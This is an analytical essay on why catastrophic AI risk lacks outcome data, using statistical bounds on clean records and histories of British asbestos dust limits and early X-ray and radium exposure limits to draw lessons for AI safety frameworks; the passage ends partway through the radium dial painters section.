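# Missing outcome data in AI catastrophe claims, compared with delayed harm from asbestos and radiation

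## How outcomes correct a safety claim, and four ways the correction can fail

A safety claim is a statement that a product, an exposure or an AI model carries no more than a stated level of risk. Regulators and manufacturers normally check such a claim against what later happens to people. This check came decades late for asbestos and radiation, and it has not happened for catastrophic AI risks because no AI catastrophe has occurred. A catastrophe here means an event such as an epidemic that someone engineered with an AI model's help, or the loss of human control over an autonomous AI system.

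AI developers nevertheless publish claims about the safety of their strongest models, and must base them on something other than a count of disasters. People who set limits for dust and X-rays once lacked a usable count of harms too. How much we can learn from their experience depends on why the outcomes were missing, which could be for several reasons.

### The ordinary loop

Suppose a highway authority sets a speed limit of 80 kilometres an hour on a bend, and the police record the crashes there. After a few years the authority compares the number of crashes with the numbers from similar bends, and lowers the limit, raises it or leaves it alone. The crash record is outcome feedback, which is information about harms that did or did not occur that people use to correct a safety claim or a limit. Calibration is adjusting an estimate or a limit until it matches the recorded frequencies.

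The speed limit is based on a claim, roughly that the bend is no more dangerous at 80 than the rest of the road. This claim is falsifiable, meaning that some observation could contradict it and that people could make that observation in practice. The second condition is harder to meet. "This bend will kill fewer than one driver in ten thousand years" is a clear statement, but nobody will live long enough to compile the crash record that could refute it.

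A road authority that does not want to wait for crashes can measure how often drivers brake hard. Hard braking is then proxy evidence, a measurement used in place of the harm because nobody can observe the harm in time. It is a good proxy if engineers have recorded both braking and crashes on other roads and found that the two go together. If there were no crashes anywhere, engineers would have only reasoning to link hard braking to danger.

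Medicine corrects safety claims about drugs in the same way, first through trials and then through reports from patients after a drug goes on sale. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, poses two questions about any trial that finds no harm: how thorough were the methods for detecting harm, and how many patients did the investigators study, for how long? A trial can miss harm if its detection methods are poor, it includes too few patients or it follows them for too short a time.

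### Delay, dilution, rarity and irreversibility

A summer without sunscreen can give a child sunburn the same day and contribute to a skin cancer that appears forty years later. The interval between an exposure and the appearance of the harm it causes is called the latency, and for asbestos cancers it runs to decades. Investigators can eventually count the cases and revise the exposure limit, but until then a limit that is far too loose produces the same clean record as a sound one, and people go on working under it.

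Correction can also fail through dilution, when harm is hidden among similar cases with other causes. Suppose a café stores its rice badly and makes five customers ill each winter, in a town where several thousand people catch a stomach bug anyway. All five blame the bug. They fall ill promptly, and in principle anyone could count their cases, but only a comparison between people who ate the rice and people who did not could reveal the cause. With so few extra cases, even a large comparison might miss it. Dilution also weakens the motive to look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to a source.

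A household that has gone ten years without a fire has learned very little about its wiring, because one house has too few fires to support an estimate. Delay and dilution are not the problem here, since fires are prompt and conspicuous, and investigators can often find the cause. Insurers deal with rarity by pooling the records of many thousands of houses, which works as long as the houses are reasonably alike.

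The last failure is irreversibility, where the first event is the one that people needed to prevent. Someone who keeps the only copy of the family photographs on an old laptop learns that the disk was unreliable when the photographs are gone. The feedback is clear but comes too late for the owner to use, though a neighbour can still learn from it and buy a second disk. Aviation has improved in much the same way. A crash is final for those on board, but investigators use it to protect later passengers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with industries that developed their safety practices by learning incrementally from accidents. They argue that irreversible or global harm removes the feedback that made gradual improvement possible elsewhere.

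Several of these problems can affect one hazard at once. Cancers from small radiation doses appear late and are hard to distinguish from other cancers. An AI catastrophe would probably be easy to notice, but it would be rare and irreversible, and waiting longer or searching health records more carefully would not supply the missing cases.

### What a clean record is worth

Years without a catastrophe are still evidence, and elementary statistics can put a value on them. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, and suppose that *n* years have passed without one. If the years are independent and equally risky, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

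(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Any larger *p* would make the clean run even less likely, so statisticians take this value as the 95% upper bound. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, when some keyhole surgeons were claiming zero deaths.

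| Years without a catastrophe | Rule of three, 3/*n* | Exact 95% upper bound on the annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300% (meaningless) | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Ten years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 30%, or 26% by the exact formula. A technology with a 10% chance of catastrophe each year would still get through ten years without one about 35% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about three centuries without a catastrophe.

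Counting in smaller units does not lower the cap on yearly risk. If people hold a billion conversations with AI models each year, ten quiet years amount to ten billion harmless conversations, and the rule caps the chance of catastrophe at three in ten billion per conversation. Over a year's billion conversations, that allows up to 0.3 expected catastrophes, which again means up to a 26% chance of at least one.

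The 26% is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, and the same clean decade is compatible with a risk of one in a million. In drug regulation, official guidance has companies use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that are reported only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect look more common than it is. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) advise analysts to state everything they already know about the event as a probability distribution, and then update it on the count. In their view, a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when someone uses it to make a decision. With AI, the count provides so little information that the estimate depends almost entirely on what analysts already know,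 so that is what the argument should be about. People who disagree about that prior information will still disagree after another year without a catastrophe.

Even the weak bound depends on the years being alike. Carter and Woolson assume independent patients who all face the same probability of harm, which is tolerable for people taking one drug at one dose. AI models change much more, and Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month. OpenAI gives a related reason for caution about safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), the company acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. If only the latest year's models resemble next year's,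 then *n* is 1 and the bound is 95%, which is close to no information. The change need not be for the worse, since safeguards may improve along with capabilities, but a run of years without a catastrophe cannot show which is improving faster.

As a result, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early on limited evidence may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed to the harm.

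### Thresholds in place of a count

AI developers have responded by testing what their models can do. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its strongest models and managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Nine of the twelve frameworks include capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These thresholds are usually conditional promises. For instance, if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, the developer will tighten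 security and restrict how people can use it. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use.

In the road example, a capability test corresponds to measuring hard braking. It may be a good proxy, but there is no equivalent of a crash record to compare it with. Most frameworks also lack a numerical risk limit that such a record could test. Bengio and colleagues observe that frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative limit on risk, unlike practice in aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, and found that many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that risk thresholds are often implicit in the responses developers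 choose, such as restricting access or delaying a release. Outsiders therefore have to infer from these responses how much risk a developer accepts.

### AI as a toxic exposure

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, compared machine learning to asbestos at a precision medicine conference in Boston on 18 June 2019 (date from Mathias, 2019, *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?*). HealthExec's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare* quotes him as saying, "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos." His reasons were that it is everywhere although nobody explicitly installed it, and that it may have latent bad effects that people come to regret when it is too late to remove it all.

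Zittrain has returned to the comparison since. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2020), which he directs, reproduced on its website, he worried about how easily medical AI can fail, and gave the example of MIT students who altered a few pixels in a picture of a cat and got Google's image software to identify it with complete certainty as guacamole. In an interview for The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), he put more weight on how useful AI is and how hard it would be to retrofit a world that had already built it into everything. Late feedback does more harm when a product is hard to remove, because what is already installed stays in place even if people respond promptly to the evidence.

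Miranda Bogen developed the idea at greater length in an essay on environmental health regulation, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). The title refers to PFAS, synthetic chemicals in products from raincoats to food packaging. Bogen recounts that around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. Her AI example illustrates dilution. People can see when software openly rejects a job applicant, but software that consistently ranks certain applicants a little lower can do as much damage over time without any single decision looking wrong.

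Bogen focuses mainly on what regulators do while the evidence is poor. In the 1970s, American agencies derived very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different statistical assumptions about low doses. In response, a 1983 National Research Council report, known as the Red Book, separated risk assessment (how large the harm is, and how sure anyone can be) from risk management (what to do about it). This made it easier to see when someone was presenting a policy choice as a scientific finding, though it did not settle the underlying science. Bogen argues that AI evaluation needs the same separation.

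Zittrain and Bogen are both concerned mainly with diffuse, cumulative harm. Bogen remarks that when people in AI policy bring up chemical and radiological risk, they mostly mean the help a model could give someone building a weapon, and that environmental regulation is a separate analogy that deserves more attention. An investigator with enough hiring records could measure the harm from a biased ranking system today, since it has already happened to many people. A count of the sick and the dead eventually corrected the asbestos limits, but a catastrophe that has not happened, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, has no victims to count. Arguments about default assumptions, and about who gets to choose them, still apply fairly well to catastrophic risk.

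Bogen also acknowledges a weakness in her analogy that affects both kinds of harm. The list of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, but new AI models keep appearing, and a minor adjustment can change how safe a model is. Asbestos fibres in the 1960s were the same minerals as in the 1930s, so illness among earlier workers was evidence of the danger to later ones. By the time anyone has counted the slow harms of an AI model released in 2026, most of its users will have switched to other models, whose risks may differ.

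## Asbestos dust limits in Britain

Asbestos is the commercial name for several minerals that split into long, flexible fibres and resist heat. Manufacturers wove the fibres into fireproof cloth, mixed them into cement and packed them around boilers and pipes. Breathing the dust can cause three serious diseases. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that slowly makes breathing harder, can develop fully within seven to nine years in very dusty work. Lung cancer tends to appear 20 to 25 years after the first exposure. Mesothelioma, an otherwise rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears after about 40 years on average, and most patients die within a year of their first symptoms.

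A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned asbestos in 1999. Latency explains part of the delay, but people also failed to act on a good deal of evidence.

### Early warnings

Mining of white asbestos, or chrysotile, began in Canada in 1879. In her report for 1898, Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos among four dusty trades whose danger to health was easily demonstrated. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. In *Asbestos*, a history for the European Environment Agency, Gee and Greenberg quote another passage in which Deane explained why a dangerous trade can look harmless. She wrote that every unhealthy industry has some old workers who appear to thrive, and that these are the ones who outlived their workmates. Convincing proof would require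 comparative mortality statistics, which she thought were practically impossible to get for a single factory with the time and means she had.

A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The patient said ten people had been working in the carding room when he joined, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906. He added that factories were now said to take considerable trouble to control dust, so the disease was less likely in future. The committee left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Nobody checked the patient's story, though that would have meant tracing only nine people.

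In 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. The British Factory Department surveyed the industry in 1910–11 and saw no serious hazard. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the working conditions were harmful.

Tuberculosis made individual cases hard to interpret. When Nellie Kershaw, an asbestos worker in Rochdale, died in 1924, the pathologist blamed the dust, but she also had tuberculosis in her lungs. In 1928 a doctor, Seiler, described severe scarring in an asbestos worker who had no tuberculosis and no other industrial exposure that could explain it. The Factory Department ordered a survey to find out whether the case was isolated.

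### The 1930 survey

The work fell to a medical inspector, E. R. A. Merewether, and an engineering inspector, C. W. Price. According to Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, about 2,200 people in Britain spent their working days in nearly pure asbestos dust. Their results cover 363 of them, of whom 95, or 26.2%, had definite scarring. The share rose steeply with years of work:

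| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with scarring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

(Gee and Greenberg give 66% for the longest-serving group, but the original table has 17 of 21.)

The inspectors also compared jobs and found that the disease was common from about the fifth year of work in the dustier ones, such as carding and weaving, but only from around the fifteenth among spinners, who worked in thinner dust. This was the beginning of a dose-response curve, which relates the size of an exposure to the frequency of harm. Merewether and Price concluded that employers had to bring dust below the level then found around spinning machines for workers to escape the full disease within a working lifetime. They expected a great reduction in scarring within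 about a decade, and wrote that records of regular medical examinations would be the only reliable test of whether the measures had worked.

They also asked why such a common disease had gone unnoticed for so long. Two of their answers were that sick workers left the industry and that it had expanded very quickly. Either can make a dangerous trade look safer than it is.

### Counting only the people still at work

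All but one of the people Merewether examined were at work that day. He heard of former asbestos workers who were at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints, but his sample did not include them. Suppose that 100 people start work together, 40 of them fall ill, and 30 of the sick then leave. A doctor who visits the factory will find 10 sick people among the remaining 70, a rate of 14% instead of 40%.

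The size of this error depends on how long people can keep working once they are ill. Asbestosis disabled people surprisingly little for several years, which is why Merewether could still find 17 cases among 21 veteran workers. He would have had almost no chance of finding mesothelioma this way, because it kills quickly and most of the people who die of it left the factory long before they fell ill. Over 70% of Britons who die of it are now older than 75, according to *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), the annual figures from the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

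The remedy is a cohort study, in which investigators trace everyone on the employment register, including those who left, and compare their deaths with deaths in the general population. Deane's comparative mortality statistics would have served the same purpose. Without them, people continued to take reassurance from healthy survivors. John Knox, the doctor at the large asbestos firm Turner Brothers, visited Canadian mines in 1952 and reported being assured that many workers over 70 were still active and vigorous. In the 1980s David Gee, then a union safety adviser, heard workers at British plants point to the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", because the evidence of harm was among the people who could not attend.

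### Counting while use is growing

When use of a hazardous product is growing, most of the exposure is too recent to have caused visible disease.

Let use grow at a steady rate *g*, so that exposure in year *t* is proportional to e^(*gt*). Adding up all exposure until the present year *T* gives e^(*gT*)/*g*. If the disease takes *L* years to appear, only exposure from before year *T* − *L* can have produced cases so far, and that exposure adds up to e^(*g*(*T*−*L*))/*g*. Dividing the second sum by the first gives

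share of exposure old enough to show disease = e^(−*gL*).

If the number of people ever exposed grows by 5% a year and the latency is 30 years, only e^(−1.5), or 22%, of them were exposed long enough ago to have become ill. Dividing the cases so far by the number of people ever exposed would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of about four and a half.

| Growth in use per year | Latency 20 years | Latency 30 years | Latency 40 years |
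|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 55% | 45% |
| 5% | 37% | 22% | 14% |
| 10% | 14% | 5% | 2% |

The formula assumes that growth has gone on for much longer than the latency. The share is smaller in a younger industry, about 15% for one that began 50 years ago and has grown 5% a year. Variation in latency raises the share. If half the cases took 20 years and half took 40, the share at 5% growth would be 25%. If an industry had kept its use constant for 60 years, half its exposure would have occurred more than 30 years ago.

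Of 775 workers in the dusty processes at the factories Merewether and Price visited, 483 had been in the industry for less than five years and only 17 for twenty or more, partly because the industry had grown and partly because workers had left. The inspectors applied the scarring rates they had found for each length of service to this workforce and estimated that rather less than one worker in eight had scarring, although four in five of the longest-serving did.

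The investigators' own method, sorting people by years since they started, largely removes the distortion caused by growth, which then misleads only those who look at raw totals. But the method needs enough people with long service. With 17 cases among 21 workers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 95%, and for a disease with a 40-year latency, the last row of the table would have had almost nobody in it.

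### Rules for the factories

Parliament received the survey in March 1930, and in 1931 Britain introduced the world's first asbestos regulations, with dust controls, medical checks and compensation. The committee that evaluated the dust rules had two factory inspectors and one representative from each of the three largest asbestos companies, according to *Double standard industrial hazards*. Its members worried that regulation would put British firms at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

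The rules applied to certain manufacturing processes and did not cover people who used the products, such as the men who lagged pipes in ships and buildings. Merewether and Price had also left most of these people out of the survey. Their reason was scientifically sound, since they wanted to know what pure asbestos did before they studied mixed dusts. In the early 1960s, the American physician Irving Selikoff examined 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure and found asbestosis in 339. Julian Peto, a statistician who later studied the Rochdale workforce, called researchers' concentration on factories a "stupid mistake".

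Enforcement was weak even inside the factories. Gee and Greenberg count two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

### Cancer at Rochdale and in South Africa

Doctors in Britain, Germany and the United States described lung cancers in asbestos workers during the 1930s and 1940s, and Germany began paying compensation for them in 1943. That year Leroy Gardner, a pathologist at an American laboratory, told his sponsors that a group of mice exposed to asbestos had developed an excess of lung tumours. The sponsors forbade publication, according to Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust*, but the British group Turner & Newall received the uncensored report.

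Turner & Newall owned Turner Brothers, whose main factory was in Rochdale. In 1953 the firm asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study deaths among its workers there. Doll found that those with at least 20 years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to stop him from publishing, but he did so in 1955. However, *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology* (Tweedale, 2007) describes how he revised his drafts in ways that suggested the dust rules had eliminated the hazard. Some have attributed these revisions to company pressure.

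Nobody could have tested that suggestion properly in 1955. The men who had died of lung cancer had breathed the dust of the 1920s and before, and few of those who had worked only in the improved conditions had yet passed the 20 to 25 years that lung cancer takes to appear. When Doll and the company updated the study in the 1960s, they wrote that the hazards to life had possibly been "completely eliminated", but that they could not say so with confidence. By 1961, only 198 men had worked in the factory for 20 years or more. Selikoff objected that investigators should follow such men for at least 30 years.

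In South Africa, a doctor named Sleggs noticed an unusual number of mesotheliomas around the country's asbestos mines. He and a pathologist, J. C. Wagner, toured the area and asked relatives and workmates how the dead had spent their lives. Gee and Greenberg put the total at 47 cases, all but two of them in people who had earlier been exposed to asbestos. Some patients had never worked in the industry and had only played on waste dumps as children. Wagner and his colleagues published in 1960, and their cases suggested that a few months of exposure could cause the disease. In London, Molly Newhouse reviewed the hospital records of 76 mesothelioma patients. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of the same asbestos factory.

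Mesothelioma is so rare without asbestos that a few dozen cases were enough to reveal the cause. Lung cancer is harder to link to asbestos because smoking, as it spread, caused many other cases.

### How the 2-fibre limit was derived

In 1968 the British Occupational Hygiene Society proposed limiting workplace air to 2 fibres of white asbestos per millilitre. Tweedale describes the society as self-appointed and made up mostly of industry physicians and scientists. The society's data came from the Turner Brothers factory.

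The aim was to hold the risk of asbestosis to about 1% over a working life. The society then needed to know how much dust would produce that much disease. Hygienists express the dose in fibre-years, where one fibre-year is a year of work in air containing one fibre per millilitre. Järvholm and Burdorf (2024), in *Asbestos and disease*, report that the estimate was 100 fibre-years for 1% of workers to develop scarring. Spread over 50 years of work, that gives

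100 fibre-years ÷ 50 years = 2 fibres per millilitre.

Someone who breathes ten cubic metres of air during a shift at this limit takes in 20 million fibres.

The 100 fibre-years figure was an estimate of harm that better data could correct, while the 1% was a choice about how much harm to accept. In the Red Book's terms, the first is risk assessment and the second is risk management. The estimate was also shaky. The factory had no reliable dust measurements from before the 1960s, so most of a veteran's dose had to be guessed. The dust rules were only 37 years old in 1968, so nobody had yet worked under them for 50 years.

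The society did not estimate how well its limit would protect anyone against cancer, although Doll's results from the same factory were by then 13 years old. This was probably partly because preventive measures for asbestos copied those for silicosis, the scarring disease of miners and stonecutters. Another reason is that doctors can find early scarring in people who are still at work, and so can relate it to dose within a reasonable time. Relating cancer to dose would have meant waiting decades for deaths in a workforce too small to produce many. The society therefore based its limit on the disease that was easiest to measure, much as limits for the first X-ray workers were based on visible burns. Some critics pointed out immediately that the limit would protect only against asbestosis.

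The government adopted the figure of 2 fibres in its Asbestos Regulations of 1969. Sweden's first limit, in 1974, was the same, so any error in the Rochdale estimate now affected Swedish workers too.

### Peto's reanalysis

Turner Brothers asked Doll to resume his study in 1972, and Julian Peto gradually took over the work. They found more lung cancer and respiratory disease than expected among people first exposed after 1933, when the dust rules were already in force. Some workers had also developed mesothelioma, although the factory used mainly white asbestos, which the industry considered safer than other kinds.

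In a 1978 reanalysis in *The Lancet*, Peto argued that earlier studies, including the one behind the 2-fibre limit, might have underestimated the risk at low levels of dust. Accurate data for levels below 2 fibres were unlikely to become available in the foreseeable future, so he proposed that regulators provisionally assume that extra cancer deaths rise in proportion to dust, even if there might be a safe threshold for asbestosis deaths. If deaths from every asbestos disease were proportional to dust, about 10% of male asbestos workers might eventually die of these diseases after 50 years at the limit. The 1968 target had been scarring in 1% of workers, most of whom would presumably have died of something else.

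This calculation also depended on past dust levels in the factory. The company believed they had been very high, with averages of 26 fibres in some jobs as late as 1972, while Peto argued that average counts after 1931 had never exceeded 15. If deaths are proportional to dust, attributing the same deaths to 26 fibres instead of 15 makes a given amount of dust look a little over half as dangerous. A company that wanted to defend the modern limit therefore had a reason to argue that past levels had been high.

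Peto later told a trade unionist in private that the limit was "wildly wrong", and regretted having criticised it so indirectly in *The Lancet*. It was still in force in October 1979, when an official advisory committee was recommending a cut to 1 fibre (Hansard, 1979). The limit for white asbestos fell to 0.5 fibres in 1984, two years after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months in an asbestos factory. The government adopted a complete ban in 1998, and it took effect in 1999. The European Union has since set a limit of 0.01 fibres for people who still have to handle old asbestos, which is one two-hundredth of the 1968 figure.

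### The deaths since

Britain used asbestos most widely between 1950 and 1980. Mesothelioma killed about 2,500 people a year in the 2010s, ten times as many as in the early 1970s. It killed 2,146 people in 2024, the latest year HSE has counted. From 1981 to 2024 it killed just over 75,000, based on the figures in HSE's *Mesothelioma mortality statistics by geographical area for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). Mesothelioma, asbestos-related lung cancer and asbestosis together kill around 5,000 people a year, according to UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026).

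Many people killed by asbestos never worked in an asbestos factory. HSE cites a study that attributed about 46% of mesotheliomas among British men born in the 1940s to work in the building industry.

### Latency or suppression?

If people knew enough about the danger of asbestos to act and did not, then asbestos is a case of ignored feedback, and it is less useful for understanding hazards where there is no feedback. The dates provide a rough test of whether people knew enough.

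| Disease | Usual delay | First reports | Statistical evidence | Main British response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 7–25 years | 1898–1906 | 1930 | Dust rules, 1931 |
| Lung cancer | 20–25 years | 1930s | 1955 | Compensation, about 1985 |
| Mesothelioma | About 40 years | 1940s–1950s | 1960–1965 | Ban, 1999 |

Latency explains little of the delay over asbestosis. Doctors and inspectors were describing sick workers within 20 years of the first Canadian mine opening, and someone could have carried out Merewether's survey in 1906. For lung cancer, latency helps to explain why there were no firm statistics until 1955, but not why the government took another 30 years to compensate victims, and then only those who also had asbestosis. Latency best explains the delay over mesothelioma, which hardly anyone could have counted much before 1950. Even so, most experts had accepted by 1964 that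 asbestos caused mesothelioma, and the ban came 35 years later.

A Dutch study estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have prevented some 34,000 of the 52,600 asbestos victims expected there between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace commissioned the estimate, and any such figure depends on what builders would have used instead of asbestos. If the estimate is roughly right, more than half the harm came from exposure after the danger was known.

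The historians who blame the industry have good documents, many of them revealed through litigation. Besides the attempt to stop Doll's first paper, Tweedale describes the resignation in 1965 of Bill Kerns, a Turner & Newall medical officer. Kerns was appalled by the dust, and the company had refused to let him publish mesothelioma cases. In 1971 another company doctor told Selikoff about several mesotheliomas at Rochdale that the published studies had left out. During the 1970s the company made Doll and Peto agree to seek its approval before publishing. The leading firms had founded their own Asbestosis Research Council in 1957. *Science or public relations* (Tweedale 2000) presents the council as a response to rising deaths and the accompanying political trouble.

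The government was also partly to blame. Doll chaired two official inquiries, one in 1968, the same year as the 2-fibre limit, and one in 1971. Both concluded that no amount of exposure was completely free from risk, but ministers kept the reports from the public until 1975.

The historian Peter Bartrip has defended the officials of 1931. His *Rejoinder* accepts that the regulations covered too few people and allowed too much dust, but says that this is clear with hindsight. His *Too little too late* warns historians that hindsight is a misleading distraction. There is some evidence that the reassurance was widely believed. In a case that reached the UK Supreme Court, the trial judge found that a man's exposure had not exceeded levels that people in the 1950s and 1960s thought unlikely to pose any real risk. In 1967 *The Lancet* argued that asbestos could save more lives than it could endanger.

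Bartrip's defence is reasonable for 1931, when nobody had good evidence of cancer, though it does not excuse the lack of prosecutions afterwards. It is much weaker for 1968, because by then Doll, Wagner, Selikoff and Newhouse had all published on asbestos and cancer, and the people who set the limit chose not to estimate the cancer risk. People believed the risk was low partly because of what companies had kept out of print.

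Latency explains, as the documents do not, why people could keep claiming that recent improvements had made disease less likely. Murray made this claim in 1906 because factories had cleaned up. Doll's drafts of 1955 and the update of the 1960s said much the same about later improvements. Each time, the workers who could have proved the claim wrong had not yet been exposed for long enough to fall ill. By the time they had, dust levels had fallen again and people could repeat the claim. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". An honest company could have made the same mistake, since even full disclosure in 1955 would not have revealed the cancer risk faced by men who had started work in 1950.

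Latency probably also made suppression easier. If mesothelioma had appeared within a year, the builders' families and doctors would have noticed it no matter what Turner & Newall did with its files. Because it took 40 years, the few early cases at a factory were important evidence, and for a time the company's own doctors might have been the only people who knew of them. In America, when a manufacturer refused Selikoff access to its records, he used the union's instead.

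Evidence that a protective measure has worked arrives just as slowly. Swedish researchers waited 30 years after their country's ban before they could show that men who started work after it had a lower risk of mesothelioma. For younger Britons, scientists have used a faster measure, the number of asbestos fibres in people's lungs. HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025) describes research on people born between 1945 and 1965, in which falling fibre counts closely matched falling rates of mesothelioma up to the age of 50. The counts have kept falling among people born later, who are still too young for their death rates to be informative. Researchers could check this proxy against deaths only because so many people had already died.

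## The first radiation limits: X-ray burns and radium paint

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and the first reports of injuries followed in 1896, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Thomas Edison and others noticed damage to eyes and skin. Edison's assistant Clarence Dally lost an arm to radiation burns and died in 1904. According to the same report, the physicist Elihu Thomson deliberately held his left little finger in the beam over several days and badly injured it.

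Burns like these appear within weeks, so X-ray users had the prompt feedback that asbestos workers lacked. Before anyone could measure the strength of a beam, operators put a hand in it and judged the tube by how red the skin became. Doctors called the amount of radiation that just reddens skin the erythema dose. By one definition, it produced a faint reddening or bronzing within 10 to 20 days in 80% of patients. The unit was rough because the result varied with the patient's complexion and the doctor's eye for colour. The erythema dose was about 6,000 millisieverts (mSv), the modern unit of radiation dose adjusted for biological effect.

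### A hundredth of a burn

In 1924 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller told the American Roentgen Ray Society how much radiation he thought an X-ray worker could take indefinitely. He had estimated that doctors and technicians working behind shielding received about a tenth of an erythema dose a month, based on the tube's current and voltage, the filters, the distance and the hours. He saw no injuries among them. He divided this figure by ten to be safe, and in 1925 published a "tolerance dose" of one hundredth of an erythema dose a month. The term meant a dose that the body could absorb without harmful effects. In Sweden, Rolf Sievert used a similar approach and arrived at almost the same figure.

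By 1934 physicists could measure X-rays in roentgens, a unit based on the electric charge that radiation produces in air. That year an international committee and an American one each set a daily limit in roentgens. For X-rays, one roentgen is close to 10 mSv.

| Limit | As stated at the time | Approximate mSv a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mutscheller, 1925 | 1/100 of an erythema dose a month | 700 |
| Sievert, 1925 | 1/10 of an erythema dose a year | 600 |
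| International committee, 1934 | 0.2 roentgens a day | 600 |
| American committee, 1934 | 0.1 roentgens a day | 300 |
| International limit since 1990 | 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years | 20 |

(The yearly figures for 1934 assume 300 working days. The American limit may have been half the international one only because the committees rounded differently.)

All the early limits were based on the absence of visible injury in people who had worked with X-rays for a few years, or a couple of decades at most. Leukaemia caused by radiation appears 2 to 25 years after exposure, and solid tumours usually take 25 to 40. Exposure within a limit could therefore leave every worker's skin unharmed and still cause many cancers. Animal experiments had shown by 1903 that X-rays could cause cancer. But the cancers seen in early X-ray workers typically grew in skin that was already badly burned, so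 it was reasonable to hope that preventing the burns would prevent the cancers too.

Mutscheller's safety factor of ten gave some protection against errors in his dose estimates and differences between people. But he had no data for choosing a margin against cancer, and ten was too small. If risk is proportional to dose, the estimates that American experts adopted in 1993 imply that ten years of exposure at the 1934 American limit would give about 12% of workers a fatal cancer. Most workers presumably received much less than the limit. Even so, by the 1940s American radiologists were dying of leukaemia more often than other doctors. Britain's 1968 asbestos limit had the same flaw.

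### The dial painters

During the First World War, a factory in Orange, New Jersey, began hiring young women to paint luminous numerals on watches and military instruments. It employed as many as 250, some only 15 years old. The paint was zinc sulphide mixed with a little radium, whose radiation made the zinc sulphide glow. The women shaped the tips of their brushes with their lips to paint fine lines, and the factory encouraged them to do so.

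*The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) gives the recipe for radium paint as about one milligram of radium to 30 or 40 grams of zinc sulphide. Three or four milligrams of the powder, the weight of a few grains of sugar, therefore contained 0.1 micrograms of radium. American experts later chose 0.1 micrograms as the most radium that a worker should carry in her body.

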